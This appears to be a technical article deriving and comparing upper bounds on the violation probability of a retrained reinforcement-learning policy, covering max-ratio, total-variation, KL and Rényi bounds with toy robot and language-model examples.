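# Bounding the probability of safety violations when a reinforcement-learning policy changes, over long episodes

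## The problem: a policy known to be safe, a changed policy, and an unsafe event

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a language model, by letting it act and rewarding good results. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Developers usually take a policy that works, measure how often it does something unacceptable, and then train it further to make it faster or to fit it to a new task. How well the measurement of the old policy predicts the new policy's behavior depends on how much the two policies differ and on how many decisions the agent makes in one run, because small differences at each decision can accumulate.

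If the new policy differs from the old one by no more than a stated amount, a mathematical bound can guarantee that its rate of safety violations stays below a stated limit. The bound's usefulness depends on how low that limit can be and how long an episode can get before the limit no longer rules anything out.

### Episodes and unsafe events

A small robot must cross a floor to a goal without driving into a hazard. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) use this task in *SPoRt* to test a method for changing a safe policy. At each moment the robot is in a state (its position, its heading and the hazard's location) and picks an action (a turn and a push forward). The motors and the floor then determine the next state, partly at random. The standard model of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a distribution μ over starting states, and a transition distribution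 P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

An episode is one complete run of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on to the last state. Its horizon T is the number of decisions. Cloete and colleagues cap their robot's episodes at 21 decisions. For a language model, T counts tokens or tool calls and can reach many thousands.

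An unsafe event is the set of episodes that count as violations. Defining safety over whole episodes allows requirements that can't be checked from any single state. In the robot test, an episode is unsafe if the robot hits the hazard or runs out of time before reaching the goal. Cloete and colleagues accept any requirement expressible in linear temporal logic, a formal language for claims about what happens always, eventually or until something else happens. The base policy π0 is the one in use before the change, and p0 is the probability that one of its episodes is unsafe. The new policy π1 has violation probability p1, and the task is to find an upper bound on p1 before π1 is deployed.

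In a toy version, the robot has two moves at each step: it can hug the hazard's edge or swing wide. When it hugs the edge, it slips into the hazard 2% of the time. The goal is 21 moves away. The base policy hugs the edge with probability 0.10 and swings wide with probability 0.90, so each step carries a 0.002 chance of slipping into the hazard, and p0 = 1 − 0.998²¹, or about 0.0412. After further training the probabilities are 0.101 and 0.899, and p1 is about 0.0416. This calculation requires the slip rate, which the developer usually does not know, and the real floor has no single slip rate.

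### Why the environment drops out

Under a policy π, the probability of a whole episode is a product of alternating terms:

μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The μ and P terms belong to the environment and the π terms to the policy. Now take one particular episode and divide its probability under π1 by its probability under π0. Both products contain the same environment terms, so these cancel, and the episode ratio is

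[π1(a₀ | s₀) / π0(a₀ | s₀)] × [π1(a₁ | s₁) / π0(a₁ | s₁)] × …

with one factor per decision. Take the toy episode in which the robot hugs the edge safely, swings wide, then hugs the edge again and slips. Its probability under the base policy is 0.10 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.02, about 0.000176. Under the new policy it is 0.101 × 0.98 × 0.899 × 0.101 × 0.02, about 0.000180. The ratio is 1.01 × 0.9989 × 1.01, or 1.019, and it would still be 1.019 if the floor were ten times as slippery.

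p1 is exactly the sum, over all unsafe episodes, of each episode's probability under π0 times its episode ratio. A bound on the episode ratio therefore gives a bound on p1, and computing it requires no knowledge of μ or P. The simplest version caps every factor at some α, so p1 is at most p0 times α to the power T. The same cancellation occurs in ordinary training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) takes the logarithm of the episode product, which turns it into a sum, and the transition terms vanish from the gradient because they do not depend on the policy's parameters. This lets a robot improve its policy without a model of the world.

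The argument has two conditions, and both can fail in practice. First, the environment must stay the same. If the new policy runs on a wetter floor, the P terms no longer cancel. Cloete and colleagues extend their theorem to that case, but the developer then needs a limit on how much the transition probabilities have changed, which requires knowledge of the environment. Second, the base policy must give some probability to everything the new policy might do. If π0 never takes an action and π1 sometimes does, the ratio is infinite and the data from π0 don't show what happens after that action. The base policy must therefore act somewhat randomly. A deterministic base policy gives every alternative action probability zero, so the bound fails if the new policy changes any action.

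### Violation probability, violation count and discounted cost

Much of the literature on safe reinforcement learning constrains expected cumulative cost rather than p1. The table in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than twenty algorithms for expected cumulative cost and only four for the probability of any violation in an episode, a requirement known as a joint chance constraint. Expected cost is convenient to constrain because it adds up over steps exactly as reward does, so the usual training methods carry over.

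Let N be the number of steps that the robot spends in the hazard, and suppose for now that the episode continues after a violation. One robot enters the hazard in 1% of its episodes and stays there for 20 steps. Another enters in 20% of its episodes and leaves after one step. The expected value of N is 0.2 for both, but the second robot is twenty times as likely to have an unsafe episode.

The expected count gives an upper bound on the probability of entering the hazard. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The probability of ever entering the hazard is therefore at most the sum, over steps, of the probability of being in it at that step, which equals E[N]. Markov's inequality, P(N ≥ k) ≤ E[N]/k for a nonnegative count N, gives the same bound when k = 1. Wachi and colleagues accordingly class a limit on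 the expected number of violations as a conservative approximation of a limit on their probability. The limit must be below 1 to constrain the probability, because a policy with one expected violation per episode may commit exactly one in every episode.

Conversely, E[N] is at most T times the violation probability, because a robot that starts outside the hazard can be in it for at most T steps. A violation probability of 0.01 therefore allows an expected count as high as 0.21 at T = 21 and 10 at T = 1,000.

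Discounting loosens the connection further. Discounted expected cost multiplies a cost incurred at step t by γ to the power t, with γ a little below 1, so late violations count for less. Mestres and colleagues show that the violation probability is at most the expected discounted count of violations divided by γ to the power T. With γ = 0.99, this division raises the limit by a factor of about 1.2 at T = 21, 2.7 at T = 100 and roughly 23,000 at T = 1,000. They still prefer γ below 1 in their experiments because training went better with it. To keep the violation probability under a target δ, they spread δ evenly over the T + 1 states of the episode, then calculate how far discounting lets the true probability exceed the target. With γ = 0.99, a 1% target weakens only to about 1.1% at 21 steps, but at 1,000 steps the limit is above 1 and so guarantees nothing. A stricter threshold fixes this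 but makes the policy more cautious.

In one common setup, a violation ends the episode, so N is either 0 or 1 and the undiscounted expected count equals the violation probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses this setup and proves that the discounted expected count is a weighted average, over all deadlines h, of the probability of a violation by step h, with weights that shrink geometrically. This average is the probability of a violation before a random deadline. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relies on the same correspondence between discounted problems and episodes of geometrically distributed length. It also notes that its averaged constraints are necessary but not sufficient for safety, and tightens them to make them sufficient up to a chosen horizon.

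With γ = 0.99, the random deadline falls after about 100 steps on average. A policy that drives into the hazard at step 500 of every episode has a violation probability of 1 but a discounted cost of only 0.0066. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the discounted cost of a 0/1 failure signal "essentially" the discounted probability of failure, and later treat it as the failure probability itself. This does little harm for short episodes but can hide nearly all of the risk in long ones. Cloete and colleagues cite the gap between discounted cost and violation probability as one reason for bounding the violation probability directly. Theorems about discounted cost, including those behind trust-region methods, must be converted before they apply to p1.

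### Measures of policy change

There are several ways to measure the size of a policy change, and their values can differ by orders of magnitude for the same change. The toy robot's shift from (0.10, 0.90) to (0.101, 0.899) is an example. In the table, P denotes the new probabilities and Q the base probabilities in one state.

| Measure | Definition | Value for the toy change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | largest P/Q over actions | 1.01 |
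| Total variation | half the sum of the absolute differences | 0.001 |
| KL divergence, new to base | sum of P × ln(P/Q) | 5.54 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL divergence, base to new | sum of Q × ln(Q/P) | 5.52 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, new to base | ln of the sum of P²/Q | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rényi divergence of order ∞, new to base | ln of the maximum ratio | 0.00995 |

The maximum ratio depends only on the action whose probability grew by the largest factor, which here is hugging the edge. The ratio limit α caps this ratio in every state. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, and ε is its per-step limit. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) leaves out the factor of one half, as noted in a footnote, which would put the toy change at 0.002. Anyone who copies an inequality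 from one paper into another has to check which convention it uses.

KL divergence is the expected log ratio of two distributions, averaged under the first, and κ denotes its per-step limit. For the toy change it is 0.101 × ln 1.01 + 0.899 × ln(0.899/0.900), which is 0.0010050 − 0.0009994. The terms for the two actions almost cancel, which is why the result is so small and why KL grows with the square of a small change. Moving the first probability to 0.102 instead would double the total variation and roughly quadruple the KL divergence.

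The direction hardly matters in this example, but it can matter a great deal. Suppose the base policy always swings wide and the new one hugs the edge half the time. The log ratio averaged under the new policy is infinite, because the new policy does something the base policy never did. The average under the base policy is only ln 2, about 0.69, which does not show that the new policy ever hugs the edge.

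Rényi divergence joins these measures into one family. For an order λ (van Erven and Harremoës write α, which already denotes the ratio limit) it is

1/(λ − 1) × ln of the sum of P^λ × Q^(1−λ).

This divergence becomes KL divergence as λ approaches 1, and the logarithm of the maximum ratio as λ grows without limit. It never decreases as λ rises. In the toy case it increases by a factor of about 1,800 between λ = 1 and λ = ∞, as the measure shifts from an average over actions to the worst single action.

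That difference matters for safety because unsafe actions tend to be rare. If further training raises the probability of some dangerous action from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the total variation is about 0.0001 and the KL divergence about 0.00036, both easy to mistake for noise, but the maximum ratio is 100. A small maximum ratio, however, does guarantee a small KL divergence, since a maximum ratio of α caps the KL divergence from new to base at ln α.

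All of these measures apply to whole episodes as well as to single decisions. Van Erven and Harremoës show that processing an outcome cannot increase a Rényi divergence, so the divergence between the two policies' distributions over episodes also limits the divergence between their rates of safe and unsafe verdicts. They also show that if one distribution is another conditioned on some event, the divergence of the first from the second is the negative logarithm of that event's probability, whatever the order of the divergence. For example, if the base policy's probability of an unsafe episode is p0 = 0.01, keeping only its unsafe episodes gives a distribution whose divergence from the original is ln 100, or about 4.6, even though every episode in it is a violation. In a random environment, a policy may be unable to produce that distribution because it does not control things like whether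 the floor is slippery. In a deterministic environment, such as when a language model only writes text, some policy that takes account of everything written so far can produce it.

### When a bound is uninformative, and when a guarantee arrives

A probability is never above 1, so an upper bound on p1 of 1 or more is uninformative (also called vacuous). A bound that multiplies p0 becomes vacuous when the multiplier reaches 1/p0, which is about 111 for the p0 of 0.009 that Cloete and colleagues measured for their base policy. A bound that adds to p0 becomes vacuous when the addition reaches 1 − p0, but it can lose its practical value much earlier. For example, adding 0.05 to a base rate of 0.001 gives a bound 51 times the base rate. An informative bound may still be too weak to act on, such as a limit of 0.5 on the probability that a robot crashes during a run.

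A policy can be safe even when the bound on its violation probability is uninformative. The toy robot's violation probability rose only from 0.0412 to 0.0416, but the developer still lacks a guarantee. There are two quite different ways to get one.

One way to obtain the bound is to derive it before the new policy runs. Cloete and colleagues call this a prior bound, and they compute it from about 10,000 episodes of the base policy. The bound is appealing because it covers every policy within the permitted distance, but it is very cautious because it has to hold for the worst of them.

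The other way is to run the new policy and count violations. This yields what they call a posterior bound, which they computed from 1,000 test episodes for each setting of their method. This bound is usually far less pessimistic because it is based on the policy that training produced rather than the worst one it might have produced. But it covers only that policy, so further training calls for a new test. Testing also causes violations. Running 1,000 episodes of a policy with a violation probability of 0.025 produces about 25 of them. These are harmless in a simulator, but on a road or in a live computer system they may be what the guarantee was supposed to prevent.

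Mestres and colleagues take an approach somewhere between the two. They run each policy during training for several episodes, estimate its violation probability and the direction in which that probability would change, and use both to choose the next step. The guarantee for the next policy is therefore based on episodes of the current one and an assumption about how quickly the constraint's gradient can change with the parameters. Confidence in the whole sequence falls in proportion to the number of updates. They acknowledge that their robot experiments do not satisfy every assumption of the theory.

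## Bounds from the largest change in any action's probability

Cloete and colleagues prove in *SPoRt* that if no action's probability rises by more than a factor α in any state, p1 is at most p0 × α^T. For the toy robot, α is 1.01 and T is 21, so the multiplier is 1.01²¹ ≈ 1.232. The theorem therefore limits p1 to 0.0507, compared with its true value of 0.0416.

The condition limits only increases in an action's probability. If a safe action becomes much less likely, the probability it loses must go to other actions, and the limit applies to those. α can't be below 1, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1.

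### A single decision

AI safety researchers have studied the case T = 1 separately. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", a design for an agent that pursues a reward without fully maximizing it. Taylor was concerned about rewards that leave out things that matter. An agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market might cause a crash, because its reward includes no penalty for one.

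A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the choices of human demonstrators. It ranks the actions by reward and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.1, it draws from the best tenth, so it picks no action more than ten times as often as the demonstrators do. In general, a quantilizer satisfies a ratio limit with α = 1/q.

Carey (2019) restates Taylor's guarantee in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If each action has a nonnegative hidden cost that averages k under the base distribution, the cost averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. If harmful actions have a cost of 1 and all others have a cost of 0, then k is p0 and the guarantee becomes p1 ≤ α × p0.

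Taylor also proved a converse. For any strategy that chooses among the same actions and has largest ratio α, some hidden cost averages k under the base distribution and αk under the strategy. This cost falls entirely on the action whose probability grew by the largest factor. A developer who wants to keep p1 below a fixed multiple of p0, but can't say which actions are harmful, therefore has to limit the largest ratio and not just some average measure of change.

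The guarantee holds only for the exact distribution. Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top fraction of demonstrations, and notes that such a network only approximates the quantilizer, so it may do worse than the theorem allows. A policy may also exceed its bound if the developer encourages a ratio limit during training but doesn't enforce it when the policy runs.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to many decisions by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty term in the reward, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best policy. Bounding the probability of an unsafe episode needs a different argument, because that probability doesn't add up over steps as the penalty does.

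### The forward recursion

Cloete and colleagues begin with a simpler event than "the episode is unsafe". They fix a set of states for each moment, S₀, S₁ and so on to S_T, and ask how likely the episode is to be in S₀ at the start, in S₁ after one decision, and so on. Let W_t(s) be the probability, under the base policy, that the episode has been in the right set at every moment up to t and is now in state s. At the start, W₀(s) equals μ(s) for states in S₀ and 0 elsewhere. After that,

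W_{t+1}(s′) = sum over s and a of W_t(s) × π0(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

for s′ in S_{t+1}, and 0 elsewhere. (For a robot with continuous positions the sums become integrals.) Adding up W_T over all states gives the probability of the whole sequence.

Let V_t be the same quantity for the new policy. Then V_t(s) ≤ α^t × W_t(s) in every state, by induction on t. The bound holds at t = 0 because both policies start from the same μ. If it holds at t, then at t + 1 the new policy's sum has V_t in place of W_t, which multiplies the sum by at most α^t, and π1 in place of π0, which multiplies it by at most another α. The transition probabilities are the same in both sums. So the bound holds at t + 1, and therefore at T.

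This argument covers Theorems 2 and 3 of the paper. Theorem 2 requires only that, at each step, the new policy makes no next state more than α times as likely as the base policy does, averaged over the states the base policy would be in. Suppose training shifts the robot from one motor command to another that moves it identically. No next state becomes more likely, so Theorem 2 holds with α = 1, even if the second command is now five times as common as before. But a developer would have to know the transition probabilities to check this condition. Theorem 3 replaces it with a stricter condition on actions, which the developer can check from the two policies alone.

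For Theorem 4, Cloete and colleagues split the unsafe event into mutually exclusive sequences of sets and add up their probabilities. When the rule is "never enter the hazard", each set is either the hazard or everything outside it, and a sequence is unsafe if it includes the hazard at least once. With T = 21 there are 22 moments, and so 2²² − 1, or about 4.2 million, unsafe sequences. The bound doesn't require listing them, because each one becomes at most α^T times as likely, and their total probability therefore grows by at most the same factor.

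### A shorter proof

The same theorem follows from the observation that the ratio limit makes the base policy a mixture containing the new one. For α above 1, define a leftover policy ρ by

ρ(a | s) = [π0(a | s) − π1(a | s)/α] / (1 − 1/α).

The ratio limit keeps the numerator from going negative, and the probabilities add up to 1, so ρ is a genuine policy. Rearranging gives

π0 = (1/α) × π1 + (1 − 1/α) × ρ.

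One can therefore run the base policy by tossing a biased coin before each decision, following π1 with probability 1/α and ρ otherwise. For the toy robot, 1/α is 0.990 and ρ always swings wide, so the old robot behaves exactly as the new one would if it automatically swung wide about 1% of the time.

With probability 1/α^T, the coin selects π1 at every decision of the episode. The coin's outcome doesn't depend on the state, so these episodes have the same distribution as ordinary episodes of π1, and a fraction p1 of them are unsafe. The base policy's violation probability is therefore at least p1/α^T, which proves the theorem.

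The proof counts an episode as safe if the coin selected ρ at least once, even if the episode ended in a violation. For the toy robot, about 19% of base episodes include such a toss, and they end in the hazard almost as often as the rest. Ignoring these violations is the only reason the limit is 0.0507 when the true value is 0.0416.

### Changed environments and temporal rules

When the environment changes along with the policy, the limit applies to the product P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s). A change in the starting distribution adds one more factor. If the factors differ from step to step, the multiplier is their product.

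Small changes in the environment loosen the bound considerably. Suppose the toy robot's floor gets wetter and the slip rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, a ratio of 1.1. The joint ratio per step is then 1.01 × 1.1 = 1.111, which compounds to 9.1 over 21 steps. The limit on p1 rises from 0.051 to about 0.38, although the true violation probability is only about 0.046. A change in starting position loosens the bound less because its factor is multiplied in once, not at every step. If no starting position becomes more than 1.5 times as likely, the limit grows by half.

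The same theorem covers rules about order and timing, such as a rule that the robot must visit a charger before it crosses the floor. Cloete and colleagues add a discrete component to the state, in this case a flag that records whether the robot has visited the charger. The recursion then runs over pairs of position and flag, and the ratio limit must hold for every pair, because the policy may behave differently once the robot has charged.

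### The longest episode the bound can cover

Setting p0 × α^T equal to 1 gives the horizon at which the bound becomes uninformative:

T = ln(1/p0) / ln α.

With Cloete and colleagues' p0 of 0.009, the numerator is 4.71. If the new policy may double any action's probability (α = 2), the bound stays below 1 for at most 6 decisions. The limit is 49 decisions for α = 1.1, 473 for α = 1.01, and about 4,700 for α = 1.001. For any α above 1, the bound exceeds 1 in long enough episodes and so gives no information about them.

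A developer usually starts from the other end, with a horizon and a target for p1. Solving for α gives

α = (target / p0)^(1/T).

The table uses the same p0 of 0.009.

| Horizon T | Largest α that keeps p1 at or below 0.1 | α at which the bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 1.048 |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 1.0047 |
| 10,000 | 1.00024 | 1.00047 |

At T = 1,000, even an elevenfold increase in the permitted violation probability lets the probability of an action that the base policy takes half the time rise only to 50.12%.

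The coin proof gives another way to read the table. The base policy differs from the new one on at most a fraction 1 − 1/α of its decisions. Multiplying this fraction by T shows that the target of 0.1 allows about 2.4 differing decisions per episode on average, whether the episode has 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. This number is close to ln(target/p0), which doesn't depend on T, so in a longer episode the same allowance is spread over more decisions.

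A safer base policy extends the horizon only modestly, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of p0. With α = 1.01, cutting p0 tenfold to 0.0009 extends the horizon from 473 decisions to 705. Keeping p0 at 0.009 and halving the permitted change to α = 1.005 extends it to 944. The developer would also need far more data to certify the lower p0.

Reducing the number of decisions is often the easiest remedy. Cloete and colleagues ran their robot's controller at a tenth of the default frequency, so the robot held each action for ten of the default time steps. Each held action involves only one random draw, so the episode ratio gains one factor instead of ten. However, the robot also reacts more slowly, which might itself raise p0.

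Accounting for when violations occur also tightens the bound, but by a smaller amount. Whether the robot first enters the hazard at step t depends only on its first t decisions, so the theorem applies to that event with t in place of T. Therefore p1 is at most the sum, over t, of α^t times the base policy's probability of a first violation at step t. For the toy robot, this lowers the bound from 0.0507 to 0.0460. The improvement is larger when the base policy's violations come early, because for late violations the exponent t is close to T.

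### How many bad decisions a hazard needs

Cloete and colleagues say that the bound is tight only in the trivial case α = 1, because the proof replaces the new policy's probabilities with α times the base policy's. These scaled probabilities add up to more than 1, so the calculation includes "artificial" probability that no real episode has. In the notation of the coin proof, the excess at each step is (α − 1) × ρ.

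I think that claim is too strong, and a counterexample is easy to build.

The excess inflates the bound only if it can end in a violation. Suppose a language model has memorized an access key of 20 tokens, and an episode is unsafe if the model writes out the whole key. The base policy gives each token of the key a probability of 0.80 after the earlier ones, so p0 is 0.80²⁰, or 0.0115. Training raises each of these probabilities by a factor of 1.1 to 0.88, so p1 is 0.88²⁰, or 0.0776. The probability of a violation therefore rises by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or 6.73. Here ρ never writes the next token of the key, so the episode is safe if any toss selects ρ, and the coin proof discards nothing. Equality also holds for any event that requires T bad actions in a row when training raises the probability of each by the full factor α.

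In the opposite case, one bad action is enough to cause a violation. Suppose that under the base policy the chance of a violation at the next step is h in every safe state, regardless of history. Then p0 = 1 − (1 − h)^T. The ratio limit raises the chance at each step to at most αh, so p1 is at most 1 − (1 − αh)^T. The function 1 − (1 − x)^T starts at 0 and flattens as x grows, so multiplying x by α multiplies the function by at most α. Hence p1 ≤ α × p0 at any horizon.

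The toy robot is one such case. Its violation probability rose by a factor of 1.0098, just under its α of 1.01. Over 1,000 decisions with the same α, the general theorem's bound would be a factor of about 21,000, while the true factor would still be at most 1.01.

Between these extremes, suppose a violation requires at least m bad actions in T steps, in any order, and the base policy takes a bad action with probability b at every step regardless of the past. The factor is then at most α^m. The probability of at least m bad actions is a constant times the integral of x^(m−1) × (1 − x)^(T−m) from 0 to b. Substituting x = bu turns this into b^m times an integral that shrinks as b grows, so raising b to αb multiplies the probability by at most α^m. With T = 100, m = 3, b = 0.01 and α = 1.1, the violation probability rises from 0.079 to 0.099, a factor of 1.24. The bound α³ is 1.33, while α¹⁰⁰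 is about 13,800.

The theorem's bound is therefore far too high for hazards that one wrong action can cause at any moment, such as a slip or a mistyped command that deletes a file. It is about right for hazards that need a long run of specific choices. The theorem uses no information about which episodes are unsafe, so its bound must cover hazards like the access key even when the actual hazard is slipping on a wet floor.

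An accident that looks like a single mistake can require many decisions. Suppose the robot can fall only at a ledge ten moves away, and training makes each move toward the ledge 1.1 times as likely. Reaching the ledge by that route then becomes 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely. If the final step over the edge is also 1.1 times as likely, falling by that route becomes 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9, times as likely. The constant-risk argument fails here because the chance of falling depends on where earlier decisions have taken the robot. The increase in risk depends on the number of changed decisions leading to the accident, including those made on the approach.

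Cloete and colleagues' unsafe event includes both kinds of hazard. A few bad turns may be enough for a collision, while running out of time takes many slow moves. In their test, the theoretical limit climbed to 1 as α approached 1.25, but the limit computed from test episodes stayed near 0.025. One would expect this result if most violations needed few bad decisions, or if training for speed never favored the sequences that lead to violations. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

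### When training changes only a few decisions

The exponent also falls if the two policies agree most of the time. At a decision where π1 and π0 give the same probabilities, the episode ratio picks up a factor of 1. If no episode contains more than k decisions at which the policies differ, the ratio is at most α^k, and so

p1 ≤ p0 × α^k.

The k decisions may come at different moments in different episodes, and the bound no longer depends on T. This version needs no assumption about the hazard, so it covers both the access key and the wet floor.

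The gain is large when k is small. With p0 = 0.009 and a target of 0.1, a policy that differs at one decision per episode may make an action up to 11 times as likely. With three such decisions α can be up to 2.23, and with five, up to 1.62. These limits are the same whether the episode lasts 21 steps or 10,000. For example, a robot that needs new behavior only when it docks could learn a substantially different way of docking under this bound.

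Ordinary training rarely produces a policy of this form. A neural network uses the same parameters in every state, so an update meant for docking also slightly changes the action probabilities while the robot crosses the floor. Even a ratio of 1.001 at each of the other decisions contributes a factor of 2.7 over 1,000 steps. To get the smaller exponent, the developer has to run the new network only in chosen states, run the original everywhere else, and know that no episode visits the chosen states more than k times.

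## Bounds from total variation, KL and Rényi divergence

When training shifts a network's probabilities slightly in almost every state, the maximum-ratio bound grows by the full factor α at each decision, as if every decision had favored the dangerous action. Total variation, KL divergence and Rényi divergence measure the same change in other ways, and each gives a different bound on p1. For example, if the toy robot's probability of hugging the hazard's edge rises from 0.10 to 0.101 and p0 is 0.0001, the maximum-ratio bound reaches 1 before 1,000 decisions and becomes uninformative, while the best of the other bounds is still below 1 after a million.

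### Total variation

Suppose the total variation between the two policies is at most ε in every state, and both policies run side by side from the same starting state, with the same random draws for the environment. This joint run is called a coupling. While the two runs are in the same state, their actions can match with a probability equal to the overlap of the two action distributions, which is 1 minus their total variation. The toy policies share a probability of 0.10 on hugging the edge and 0.899 on swinging wide, so they can choose the same move 99.9% of the time.

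After the same action, the shared draws lead both runs to the same next state, and the argument repeats. The runs therefore stay identical for all T decisions with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. Identical runs are either both safe or both unsafe, so the new policy can commit a violation that the base policy avoids only if the runs have separated. Hence

p1 ≤ p0 + 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a linear version for language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far. The proof shows by induction that each token adds at most ε to the total variation between the two policies' distributions over texts, which gives a bound of Tε after T tokens. This is close to the coupling bound when Tε is small. At T = 1/ε, the linear bound reaches 1, while the coupling bound is about 0.63.

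No bound that uses only p0, ε and T can improve on the coupling bound, because some pairs of policies attain it. Suppose that at each decision, both policies keep a robot driving with probability 1 − ε. With the remaining probability ε, the base policy parks safely for the rest of the episode and the new policy drives into a hazard. A robot that keeps driving through all T decisions reaches a bridge, which collapses with probability r. Then p0 is (1 − ε)^T × r, and p1 is 1 − (1 − ε)^T + p0, which is exactly the bound.

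The weakness of this bound is that the added term does not depend on how safe the base policy was. With ε = 0.001, ten decisions add one percentage point to the limit whether p0 is one in a hundred or one in a billion. Holding the addition below one percentage point over 10,000 decisions would require an ε below about one in a million.

### The KL divergence of a whole episode

The episode ratio is a product with one factor per decision, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum over the new policy's episodes gives the KL divergence from new to base for whole episodes, written K here. In each state, the average log ratio over the new policy's actions is the KL divergence between the two policies in that state. So

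K = sum over t of the average, over the states s_t that π1 visits, of KL(π1(· | s_t) from π0(· | s_t)).

This is the KL chain rule. Li and colleagues prove it token by token for the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new one, and the same proof works with the policies swapped. The environment's terms cancel in the ratio, so they add nothing to K. If the divergence from new to base is at most κ in every state, then K is at most Tκ. For the toy robot, κ is 5.54 × 10⁻⁶, so K is 0.00554 over 1,000 decisions and 0.554 over 100,000.

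K can be far below Tκ when training changes only a few decisions, because unchanged decisions add nothing to K. A policy that raises the probability of hugging the edge from 10% to 52% at one decision, and changes nothing else, has roughly the same K as the toy robot after 100,000 decisions. A bound that depends only on K therefore gives both policies roughly the same limit.

K can be small even when the change is large in some contexts. Li and colleagues consider a context that occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1, while every other context has a divergence of 0. The total is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the maximum is still 1.

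### From K to a limit on p1

By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(K/2). (In the convention of van Erven and Harremoës, without the factor of one half, it reads V²/2 ≤ K.) For whole episodes, the inequality gives

p1 ≤ p0 + √(K/2).

Li and colleagues illustrate their own bounds with a response of 4,096 tokens, a per-token KL limit of 0.0001 and a per-token total variation limit of 0.005. With these values, the coupling argument gives a bound of almost 1 on the total variation between the two distributions over responses, since 0.995 to the power 4,096 is about one in a billion. Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √(0.4096/2), or about 0.45.

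The improvement comes from random variation between episodes. Over T decisions, the new toy robot hugs the edge 0.001 × T more times on average than the old one. Under either policy, this count varies between episodes with a standard deviation of about 0.3 × √T. The average difference stays below this standard deviation until T reaches about 90,000, so many shorter episodes of one policy look like ordinary episodes of the other. A coupling that matches actions one by one can't use this overlap, because it treats two runs as completely different once a single move differs.

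Pinsker's inequality still adds to p0, which is wasteful when p0 is tiny. A better method reduces each episode to its verdict, safe or unsafe. Processing an outcome can't increase a divergence, so the KL divergence between the two verdict distributions is also at most K:

kl(p1, p0) = p1 × ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) ≤ K.

The limit on p1 is the largest value that satisfies this inequality. It has no simple formula, but a computer finds it at once by repeated halving of an interval. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, use the same reduction to prove limits on how well statistical methods can perform, and they collect closed forms that are easier to work with. The simplest one is

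p1 ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p0).

To derive it, we can write kl(p1, p0) as p1 × ln(1/p0) plus (1 − p1) × ln(1/(1 − p0)), minus the entropy of a coin with bias p1. The second term is nonnegative and the entropy is at most ln 2, so p1 × ln(1/p0) − ln 2 is at most K.

This formula is nearly exact when K is large and poor when K is small. With p0 = 0.0001 it gives 7.5% even if the policies are identical. Gerchinovitz and colleagues also list a refinement that replaces ln 2 with ln(2 − p0), which hardly matters for a rare event. For small K they have a refined form of Pinsker's inequality, which they credit to Ordentlich and Weinberger (2005):

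p1 ≤ p0 + √(K / max{ln(1/p0), 2}).

For the toy robot at T = 1,000, ordinary Pinsker gives a limit of 5.3%, the refined form gives 2.5%, and solving the kl inequality directly gives 0.25%. The closed forms are useful for showing how the limit scales, but a developer can solve the inequality numerically and, in this example, get a limit at least ten times lower.

K and p0 alone cannot give a tighter upper bound on the violation probability. Suppose we multiply the base policy's probabilities for all unsafe episodes by one factor, so that they total p1, and those for all safe episodes by another, so that they total 1 − p1. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the base is exactly kl(p1, p0), and in a deterministic environment some history-dependent policy produces this distribution. A tighter bound therefore requires more information about the policy change than its average log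 ratio.

### Rényi divergence

Rényi divergence supplies that information, because it depends on how widely the episode ratio varies as well as on its average logarithm. Write R for the episode ratio. Then p1 is the average, over base episodes, of R times an indicator that is 1 for unsafe episodes and 0 for safe ones. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by separate averages of powers of its factors. For any order λ above 1 it gives

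p1 ≤ p0^((λ−1)/λ) × (average of R^λ over base episodes)^(1/λ).

By definition, the average of R^λ is exp((λ − 1) × D_λ), where D_λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ from new to base for whole episodes. Substituting this gives

p1 ≤ (p0 × exp(D_λ))^((λ−1)/λ).

Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, states this inequality for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the published output of a database. The inequality limits how much more likely a "bad" set of outputs becomes when that person contributes a record. This set corresponds to the unsafe event here.

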